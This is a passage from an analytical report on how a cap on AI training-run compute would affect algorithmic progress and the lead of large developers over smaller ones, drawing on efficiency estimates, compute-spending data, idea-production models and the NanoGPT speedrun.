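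The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restricts research on algorithms as well as training runs, partly because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. Forethought concludes that if much of that fall depended on training runs getting larger, capping their size would by itself hold back progress for longer than the treaty's drafters assumed, and there would be less need to restrict research. But the same reasoning makes past progress a worse guide to future progress. If each scale of training has its own set of useful methods, there could be more or fewer of them at 10^25 FLOP than at smaller scales.

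### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, accepts that the usual estimates of algorithmic progress are too high when training compute is fixed, but thinks the error is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he mainly asks whether AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms without more chips. To answer that, he needs the rate of progress at constant training compute, because an inflated rate would also inflate estimates of the returns to research. Forecasting progress under a compute cap requires the same rate.

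He guesses that companies measure progress by comparing each new model with what their methods of a few months or a year earlier could have done. If so, both sets of methods already include the Transformer, and its growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out. Only the newest improvements can inflate the result, and only by as much as training runs have grown since the last comparison.

He illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. In the usual calculation, the company uses the 2025 scaling curve to work out how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. In the corrected calculation, it trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only the 2025 budget, then works out how much compute the old methods would have needed to match that model instead.

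| Illustrative numbers | Usual calculation | At fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result | 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

A real company could find a larger or smaller difference. If its new methods gained from scale as steeply as Transformers did over LSTMs, a 3.3-fold gain at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would shrink to about 2.2-fold at 10^25 FLOP. That is still more than a doubling in a year, which supports Davidson's view that the correction for a single year is modest. But the correction compounds under a long cap. Over five years, a gain of 3.3-fold a year compounds to about 410-fold, compared with about 98-fold for a gain of 2.5-fold a year.

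His reply is also a weaker defense of estimates that span a decade. Those estimates compare recent models with methods from before the Transformer, and training runs grew by many orders of magnitude in between.

Companies could settle the question by publishing the corrected calculation. For each generation of methods, outsiders would need the performance at several levels of compute, including the budget of the previous generation's best model, along with the older methods' scaling curve. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have released aren't enough, because they plot loss against time. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out that the data would have to come from inside the companies, and Kaplan acknowledges that labs rarely share even their loss curves.

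### Who benefits when everyone trains at the cap

Gundlach and colleagues argue that large developers have gained more from new algorithms than small developers have. This makes sense for the past, when large developers also trained the largest models, but it does not apply to developers who all train at the same cap. If two companies each train with 10^25 FLOP and use the same method, they get the same f(C), even if one owns a hundred times as many chips.

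If an incumbent's efficiency advantage depends on scale, a cap that shrinks its training runs could also shrink that advantage. In the earlier example, the leader's methods stayed four times as efficient as the follower's when the leader's runs shrank from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. If the advantage instead grew with scale as steeply as the Transformer's over the LSTM, it would fall from four times at 10^26 FLOP to about 1.6 times at 10^25.

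Developers who can't afford a run at the cap, however, would gain less from such improvements. A new method that behaved like the Transformer would be worth about six times as much at 10^25 FLOP as at 10^23, so a company stuck at 10^23 would fall further behind even if everybody adopted the method on the same day. How many companies this affects depends on the level of the cap. Sanderson and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a somewhat weaker chip than the H100. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about twice as many hours on H100s, so some followers can already do runs near that size.

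The larger developer may still be more likely to discover such methods. An improvement that helps only near the cap can look useless in a small trial, and a company with few chips can't run many large ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, expects labs with plenty of compute to keep an edge because even their mid-sized experiments are big enough to show these effects. Under a cap, that edge would last only until other developers learned of the method, since they could then use it at the same scale.

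## What a large chip fleet and staff buy below the cap

How much extra chips would speed up a developer's search for improvements depends on whether research is slowed by a shortage of chips, a shortage of people, or the wait for each result.

### From an idea to a run at the cap

The startup Magic trains trillion-parameter models with far fewer chips than the leading labs. To judge a change to the model, the optimizer or the data, Magic trains three models whose compute spans a factor of 100. It fits a power law to their losses and keeps the change if the fit suggests it will help at full scale. Magic tries its recipe at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and does a full-scale run every few months.

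Suppose a developer follows this routine under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and one of its researchers proposes a new optimizer. Training three test models of 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP takes about 12,500 H100-hours in total if the chips run at a quarter of their peak speed. A developer with 1,000 chips could finish the set in half a day and run about 700 such sets in a year. At this stage a large staff is worth more than a large fleet, because keeping up that pace would take many people to think of ideas, write the code, make sure each comparison with the old method is fair, and decide whether a slightly steeper line reflects a real improvement.

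A test at a tenth of the cap uses as much compute as 90 sets of small trials. It would take the same 1,000 chips about 47 days, so they could run fewer than eight a year even if they ran nothing else, while 100,000 chips could run almost 800. Large tests matter because small ones can be misleading. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. A developer with few chips has to combine many changes in each large test, and if the result is disappointing, it can't easily tell which change caused it.

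A bigger fleet can run many tests side by side and, up to a point, shorten a single run by spreading it over more chips. But researchers still have to wait when the design of one experiment depends on the result of another. Magic's early attempts to scale up kept failing in different ways, and the company had to find and fix bugs and make training stable before it could make much use of new ideas. Ten times the chips would probably not have made that work ten times faster.

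### How much compute goes to experiments

AI companies already use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of their released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. The last column below is a rough conversion that assumes $2 per H100-hour and a quarter of peak speed, so a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million.

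| Company | R&D compute spending in a year | Share spent on final runs | Runs of 10^25 FLOP the budget would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | About 220 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | About 10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | About 6 |

The shares are rough. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. It also guessed that the GPT-4.5 run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family. The shares measure dollars rather than operations, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of operations is probably somewhat lower. Besides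 experiments, the remainder includes synthetic data and models that the companies trained but never released.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can skip experiments whose results they already know. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

If final runs take only a tenth of a leader's research compute, a cap that shrinks them doesn't free many chips. If OpenAI had done no final runs in 2024, it would have had about 11% more compute for everything else. A cap would help much more by shrinking realistic tests. When full runs use 10^26 FLOP, a test at a tenth of full scale uses 10^25. If a cap brings full runs down to 10^25, such a test needs only 10^24, and the same chips can do ten times as many.

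Chip fleets have grown much larger since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training that year and about $2.7 billion on serving, which puts its research share nearer 60%. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure for all purposes, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI.

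Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, running for a year at a quarter of peak speed, could do nearly 700 full runs of 10^25 FLOP or almost 7,000 tests at a tenth of that size. OpenAI's researchers probably couldn't think of 7,000 changes a year worth testing at that size. With that many chips and a low cap, people and waiting time would limit the pace much more than they do now.

### What past inventions needed

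The price of a realistic test may exaggerate what it takes to invent something. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at what researchers had actually used. Barnett, who also worked on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, went through the published descriptions of Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into them. For each one Barnett found the original paper and added up the compute of every model trained for it. Where possible, Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some examples, with that speed converted to H100s:

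| Innovation | Year | Operations in the paper's experiments | Chips, as H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | Less than a tenth of one |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures across chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P, which combines several ways of splitting a model across chips | 2021 | Negligible | About 480 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown |
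| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | Unknown |

About half of the innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that even very strict limits on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That conclusion is about limits on research, which a per-run cap doesn't impose. But judging by these figures, a follower with a single modern server could probably have made many of the discoveries behind current models.

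The catalog is less encouraging for small developers than it first appears. Thirteen of the 36 innovations are faster ways of doing the same mathematics. They save time, memory or money, but they don't directly give a better model for the same number of operations, which is what matters under a cap on operations. Nearly all thirteen are in the half that needed the least compute. Of the other 23 innovations, only eight or nine fit within GPT-2's training compute.

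The discoveries that needed little compute are also mostly old. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of this growth. All eight innovations from 2024 needed more compute than GPT-2, and seven of them needed between 6 × 10^22 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

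Even the most expensive entry, multi-token prediction, would use little compute compared with a run at the cap. It would occupy 1,000 H100s for 18 days at a quarter of their peak speed and cost less than $1 million. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation that needs substantial compute would take 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of a 10^25 FLOP run, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. A cap might slow this growth, since researchers would no longer have to show that their methods work on ever larger models.

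The catalog's omissions are probably more important. Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the final paper. If researchers tried 50 ideas on that scale for every one that worked, a discovery like multi-token prediction would cost over $40 million. The totals also exclude later tests at larger scale, the earlier research that each invention built on, innovations that closed labs kept private, and all post-training. On the other hand, the figures may overstate how much compute the researchers needed, since they had no particular reason to economize. Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

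### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A developer with few chips could try to make up for them with better judgment: careful design, more theory, and a good sense of which ideas to test. Economists describe this kind of trade with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

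F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is researchers' labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a developer with little of one can make up for it with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other contributes. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

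Suppose γ is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1. If σ is 2, a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips raise research effort about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, they don't quite double it. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes this limit as a ceiling on how fast progress can go with fixed compute, no matter how many researchers a lab adds or how quickly they think. Because the two inputs have equal weights here, a hundred times the chips with the same staff wouldn't quite double research effort either when σ is 0.5.

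To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that labs choose the cheapest mix of compute and people for a given research effort. A lab should then increase its compute per employee by σ percent when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even faster. That gives σ = 2.58, which would make researchers and compute very good substitutes.

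In their second version, K is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. A FLOP got cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew so much that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still shifted their spending toward compute, so they probably can't replace experiments with researchers. The estimate is σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

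The two estimates disagree because they measure compute in different units. The first is right if an experiment of a given size stays just as useful as models grow. The second is better if experiments have to grow with the models, as they would for methods whose benefits depend on scale.

The data can't settle this because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every lab and year, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant. The exact ratio doesn't matter, and neither does a permanent difference between labs, but they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Their ratio also looks very different from Epoch AI's figures, which show OpenAI spending about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs. Part of the difference is in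 the definitions, because Whitfill and Wu's ratio compares research with all training spending, including runs that never led to a release.

Researchers inside the labs mostly expect experiments to be hard to replace. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five of them to imagine that AI systems had increased their company's research labor 900-fold. According to the paper's summary, they thought compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labor for the parts of research that AI can't do.

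A cap would ease this bottleneck under either version, because the frontier would stop moving. Each added chip would let a developer run more near-cap experiments, which would get cheaper as chips improved. Small developers could run tests they can't afford now. A leader would have the compute for many more, but if people and experiments are complements, it wouldn't have the staff to use them all. With equal weights, a leader with 50 times a follower's compute and five times its staff has about nine times the follower's research effort if σ is 0.5, and about 22 times if σ is 2.

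### What a 3.5-fold advantage in compute is worth

Progress doesn't speed up in proportion to research effort. Two teams working at once may make the same discovery, and some experiments can't start until others finish. Whitfill and Wu account for this by modeling the pace of progress as proportional to F^λ, where λ is at most 1.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for Forethought, puts a number on the loss. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may amount to research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. The extra compute pays for both more experiments and more AI researchers. If speed is proportional to compute raised to a power p, then

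3.5^p = 1.9, so p = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

This is close to a square root, so a lab needs about four times the compute to work twice as fast. The exponent is an assumption about how imperfectly research can be split into parallel work, and Parrack presents the result as approximate. The table shows how much the result depends on the exponent, using Parrack's ratio and two others from Epoch AI's estimates.

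| Compute advantage | Speed if p = 0.4 | Speed if p = 0.5 | Speed if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (OpenAI over SpaceXAI, whole fleets, end of 2025) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 3.5 (Parrack's example) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 35 (OpenAI over MiniMax, R&D spending) | 4.1 | 5.9 | 8.4 |

Among the largest labs, then, differences in fleet size would not dramatically change research speed. The square root would still leave a large gap between a leader and a small follower. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but competing American companies split that compute and repeat some of each other's experiments.

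A modest difference in speed can compound quickly. If a follower triples its efficiency every year, a leader moving 1.9 times as fast improves its own about eightfold, so the ratio between them grows 2.7-fold a year. This assumes that the follower copies nothing and that improvements don't get harder to find as the leader moves ahead. A power law also implies that extra chips always help at least a little. Epoch AI has modeled a stricter case, in which the amount of research that can usefully happen in parallel has a ceiling that rises only as the technology for parallel work improves. A leader already at that ceiling would gain no speed from a larger fleet.

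### Two developers with fewer chips

DeepSeek and Magic have both got more out of a training run than richer developers did. DeepSeek used 2.8 million H800-hours to train V3. Meta reported about 31 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, and V3 beat it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own comparison. DeepSeek had the weaker chips, so better hardware doesn't explain the elevenfold difference. Much of it comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which passes each token through only some of the parameters, while Meta chose a simpler network that uses all of them for every token.

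DeepSeek's hours cover the final training, not the research that led to it. Barnett's catalog gives a partial idea of how much compute that research used. Five of the 17 innovations listed for V3 were DeepSeek's own, and the published experiments for them used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total. That is roughly a sixth of the compute used in V3's final run, assuming the chips in that run operated at a third of their peak speed. Failed experiments would add to the total, perhaps a great deal. The other 12 innovations came from elsewhere, including American companies with much larger fleets.

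Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's inventions as examples of great research taste, but points out that if the leader and a follower benefit equally from a new trick, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Without a cap, the follower therefore has to keep inventing things the leader can't use, but with a cap it only needs to match the leader's methods.

Magic reported more extreme results in September 2026. The company said its pretraining recipe was more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models, which are pretrained models that anyone can download. The advantage varies with the rival model and the text. On worked solutions to private math problems, Magic needed one-fifteenth of the compute of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and less than a hundredth of that of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Magic selects its training data to favor programming and AI research over subjects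 such as local news, and an advantage in the favored fields doesn't carry over to every other field.

Magic made these gains with very little full-scale training. The main runs of its last four generations total about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a single run at a cap of 10^25, though this excludes all the smaller tests. The gains came from tens of changes whose effects multiplied. Efficiency rose only 1.9-fold between late 2024 and early 2026, then 11-fold by July and another 24-fold by September. Early in 2026 Magic's recipe was still less efficient than those of Nvidia, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, so some of the rise was catching up, but the final 24-fold gain took it well past all three.

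Both examples are successes, and developers with small fleets who found nothing useful have less to publish. Magic also couldn't compare itself with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies that would matter most under a cap, because they don't release their base models. It may therefore have found methods those labs lack or rediscovered what they already knew.

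## Diminishing returns to research and what they do to a lead

A leader that does research 1.9 times as fast as a follower pulls further ahead every year if each improvement takes no more effort than the last. In most fields, later improvements take more effort. This slows the leader but doesn't necessarily let the follower catch up, because a follower that has to make its own discoveries runs into the same difficulties later.

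### The law of idea production

Economists usually describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. For algorithmic efficiency, A, it becomes

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. R is research input, which combines people with compute for experiments, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, as before, measures how well research effort works in parallel. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

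growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is zero, a constant research input raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the same input produces half the original yearly percentage gain once a developer's methods have become four times as efficient.

The returns parameter, r = λ/β, combines the two effects. In the long run, a lasting 1% rise in research input raises efficiency by r percent. To keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, a developer has to multiply its input by 2^(1/r) each time efficiency doubles. That means quadrupling the input if r is 0.5, doubling it if r is 1, and raising it by about 41% if r is 2.

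When R is constant, the equation has a simple solution:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθR^λ × t

So A^β rises in a straight line, and the slope depends on how much the developer puts into research.

### What economists found outside AI

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the growth of output in various industries, products and firms with the research effort behind it. Effort had risen substantially almost everywhere, while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. Doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8% a year.

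Chip density doubled about 20 times over the period in which research effort rose 18-fold. Dividing the growth rate of density by the growth rate of research effort gives an r of about 5, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. For the productivity of the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies an r of about 0.32, so each doubling would take nearly nine times the research effort of the one before. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a firm would gain far more from a larger research budget in the first case.

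The well-known figure for the US economy rests on weak evidence. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, refitted the same data and got an r of about 0.25. But research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly from 1948 to 2014 that the 67 yearly observations provided only about as much information as three for distinguishing λ from β. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity. Anyone who already believes that research drives productivity can still use the estimate, but the data add little support for that belief.

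### Estimates for software and AI

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for several kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimization | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

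Stockfish has by far the best data. Its developers publish its playing strength over time, which Erdil and colleagues converted into compute savings at 255 points. They measured research input by the number of tests the project ran each day to check proposed changes. The fit gives a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. Here the data do support the idea that more research input brings faster progress, but they can't establish whether r is above or below 1.

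The other four estimates each use a single average rate of progress and measure research input by the number of people publishing on the subject. The ranges cover 90% of the probability, and their width is justified. A high r doesn't imply fast progress. Efficiency doubled every nine months in computer vision and about every six years in linear programming, but far fewer new researchers entered linear programming, so the two values of r are not very far apart.

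Many estimates of r, including the one for chips above, come from dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This works if both have grown steadily for a long time, but it can fail badly otherwise. For example, a lab with a constant budget still makes progress, so dividing by its zero input growth would give an infinite r. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the value from the full fit.

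The current estimate for AI models uses this same shortcut. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes efficiency as tripling each year and research input as tripling too, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Two of its authors, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and a first draft. The paper also lists other estimates of the yearly efficiency gain, and the choice among them matters a great deal:

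| Yearly efficiency gain | r if research input triples each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the value used) | 1.0 |
| 10-fold (all of training) | 2.1 |

The growth of research input is also uncertain. Staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but labs don't publish how they divide their research spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and efficiency growth has not sped up to match, r is below 1.

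A cap on training runs is another reason to lower the figure. With the made-up numbers Davidson uses to correct for growing training runs, r would fall by about a quarter. By contrast, *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses an r of 1.25, based on Erdil and colleagues' results for several kinds of software. An r around 1 is a reasonable guess for AI, but 0.5 and 2 are both easy to defend.

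### A contest with one target

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows in more detail how improvements get harder to find. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as quickly as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Each new record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed and build on it.

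The first NanoGPT speedrun record, in May 2024, was 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had cut it to about three minutes by January 2025, and it stayed there until July. It then fell another 20% in three months, although a commenter on the same post had thought the contest was saturated. The record reached 1.43 minutes by March 2026. Backlist (2026), a site that collects links, lists a time of 77.34 seconds for that June, about 35 times as fast as the first entry.

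The pause in 2025 is hard to interpret from the times alone, because nobody was paying a fixed team to work on the problem. METR (2026) therefore tried to estimate the hours of work behind each record. Its researchers interviewed two prolific contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort from the code, then scaled up the model's figures because they were lower than the contestants' own. The estimated total was about 1,650 hours up to April 2026. At $150 an hour, each 1% cut in training time cost roughly $200 of labor before about January 2025 and about $2,500, or 16 hours, after that.

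Much of that twelvefold rise seems to have come from a shift toward new inventions. An earlier METR note (METR 2026) sorted the first 77 records by origin. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work for 3-fold, and new inventions for 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. An invention took about eight times as many hours as an imported technique for the same percentage gain. The contestants began by catching up with other people's published research, and further gains took more work once they had to invent techniques themselves.

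Since then, the hours needed for each further 1% have been surprisingly stable, hardly changing between three minutes and one and a half even though efficiency doubled. That implies a β close to zero in the equation. One explanation from contestants is that good ideas were running out but their tools and intuition were improving. METR doubts that the stability would hold over a wider range. The estimates are also too rough to exclude a moderate β. Stockfish's value of 0.48 would raise the hours per 1% by only about 40% over one doubling of efficiency, and an increase that small could easily go unnoticed because the AI model's estimates agreed only weakly with what contestants remembered.

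The published records also leave out most of the work. Contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One spent about three days trying roughly 30 ideas before finding one that worked, and one reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion that METR's total doesn't include. The records also omit people who tried but never set a record. The number of participants is a poor guide to research input, since ten of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup.

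In a related contest that counts training steps instead of time, a small gain can take thousands of attempts. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents did about 10,000 trial runs, using 14,000 hours of H200 chip time, to cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later lists a result of 2,726 steps by a newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5, so the difficulty of finding the next idea depends partly on the ability of the researcher or model looking for it.

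A record-setting run on eight chips uses about a thirty-millionth of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run, so the contest is a poor test of improvements that only help at large scale. Some of the tricks fit only this model and this target, but others have carried over to much larger models. The most notable is Muon, an optimizer that contestants invented for the speedrun and that the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

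### Two developers who share nothing

The effect on a lead is easiest to see in a simple model, which is an illustration and not a forecast. Two developers start with equally efficient methods and follow the same law. The leader has k times the follower's research input, neither input changes, and neither developer learns anything from the other. The solution for constant R then gives

A of the leader after t years = A of the follower after k^λ × t years

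The follower goes through the same history as the leader, but more slowly. Suppose k is 3.5 and λ is 0.51, which match Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. The follower then reaches the leader's second-year level 1.8 years after the leader did, and the leader's tenth-year level almost nine years after.

β does not appear in k^λ. How fast ideas get harder to find therefore makes no difference to the delay, which keeps growing by about 0.9 years for every year that passes. β does determine how much the delay is worth. As time goes on, the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's approaches k^r:

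| r | Long-run efficiency ratio when k = 3.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 12 |

The next table follows the case where r is 1, and assumes that the leader's efficiency triples in the first year.

| Year | Leader's A | Leader's gain in that year | Follower's A | Ratio | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0-fold | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.0-fold | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
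| 5 | 21 | 1.4-fold | 8.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.2-fold | 23 | 2.9 | 8.9 |

By year 10 the leader has run into strongly diminishing returns and is improving by only 20% a year, but its lead is larger than ever by both measures. The follower is also improving slowly, and it has fewer resources.

A nine-year lead is less overwhelming than its length suggests, because progress is slow during those years. On the capability scale from Ho and colleagues' study of benchmarks, an efficiency ratio of 3.5 corresponds to about 0.2 units, or around two-thirds of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which a customer might not care much about. A ratio of 12 would correspond to about 0.4 units, somewhat more than the difference between those two models.

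If the leader already has better methods when the cap takes effect, the ratio still approaches k^r, because the early history matters less and less. If an incumbent starts four times as efficient, the ratio would fall toward 1.9 if r is 0.5 and rise toward 12 if r is 2. In the first case, the follower would be catching up by that measure, but the delay would still grow by the same 0.9 years each year, on top of whatever it was at the start.

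The ratio levels off only if β is above zero. If β really were zero, as over the last doubling in the speedrun, the ratio would grow without limit.

These results are sensitive to both exponents. For computer vision, the 90% range of r would put the long-run ratio between about 3 and 21. The exponent λ is no better known. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies of patents and national research, most of which put the exponent on research input between 0.1 and 0.5. With λ at 0.2, the delay at the leader's year 10 would be under three years instead of nine. With λ at Stockfish's 0.39, it would be about six years.

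The model also leaves out luck. Real progress comes in jumps, as in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions. A follower could make such a discovery first, though a leader that tries more ideas is more likely to. The equation assumes that A has no upper limit and that research input doesn't depend on A. The second assumption would stop being true if AI systems did much of the research.

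### When research budgets keep growing

Constant budgets are an unusual assumption for AI companies. Suppose instead that both developers double their research input every year and the leader always has 3.5 times as much. The follower will then have the leader's present input in

ln k / ln 2 = ln 3.5 / ln 2 ≈ 1.8 years

After the first few years, the starting point matters little, and the follower trails the leader by 1.8 years. That delay stays constant for as long as the doubling continues, whatever λ and β are. The efficiency ratio still approaches k^r. If r is 1, both developers double their efficiency each year, and the ratio stays at 3.5.

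Faster growth shortens the delay. If both inputs tripled each year, which is closer to the recent growth of staff and chips, the delay would settle at about 14 months. If they grew only 1.3-fold a year, the delay would lengthen toward almost five years. Followers would therefore end up further behind in time if a cap on training runs made investors less willing to pay for new chips, even if growth slowed equally for everyone.

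A follower can close the gap by increasing its input faster than the leader. If it triples its input each year while the leader doubles its own, the two inputs are equal after about three years, and the efficiency ratio then shrinks toward 1 if both spend the same from then on. Diminishing returns help by reducing the advantage the leader gets from its earlier discoveries, but they do not produce convergence on their own when the ratio of inputs stays the same.

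### When ideas reach the follower

The picture changes if the follower doesn't have to rediscover everything. Suppose that each of the leader's ideas reaches the follower after s years, through papers, departing employees or some other route, and that the follower can put it to use at once. The follower is then never worse off than the leader was s years earlier:

A of the follower at time t ≥ A of the leader at time t − s

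The delay therefore can't exceed s, however large the leader's budget. It can be shorter, since the follower may make some discoveries itself.

If ideas take s years to spread, the efficiency ratio can't exceed the leader's improvement over the last s years, and in that case diminishing returns help the follower. In the example with constant inputs and a one-year delay, the ratio is at most 1.4 in year 5 and 1.2 in year 10, compared with 2.5 and 2.9 without copying. This limit keeps falling toward 1 as the leader slows down, although the follower may remain a full year behind.

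The ratio doesn't have to fall if budgets grow. If both developers double their input every year and r is 1, the leader's efficiency also keeps doubling, so a one-year lag in copying allows a ratio of up to two indefinitely. A two-year lag would make no difference in the long run, because the follower would reach the leader's earlier efficiency through its own research in 1.8 years.

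## How much efficiency is left to find

Under the law of idea production, algorithmic efficiency can rise forever, though ever more slowly. If efficiency has a ceiling, a follower that keeps improving will eventually reach it too, and the leader's advantage will disappear. The closer today's methods are to the best possible use of a fixed number of training operations, the sooner that could happen, but nobody knows how close they are.

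### Three possible limits

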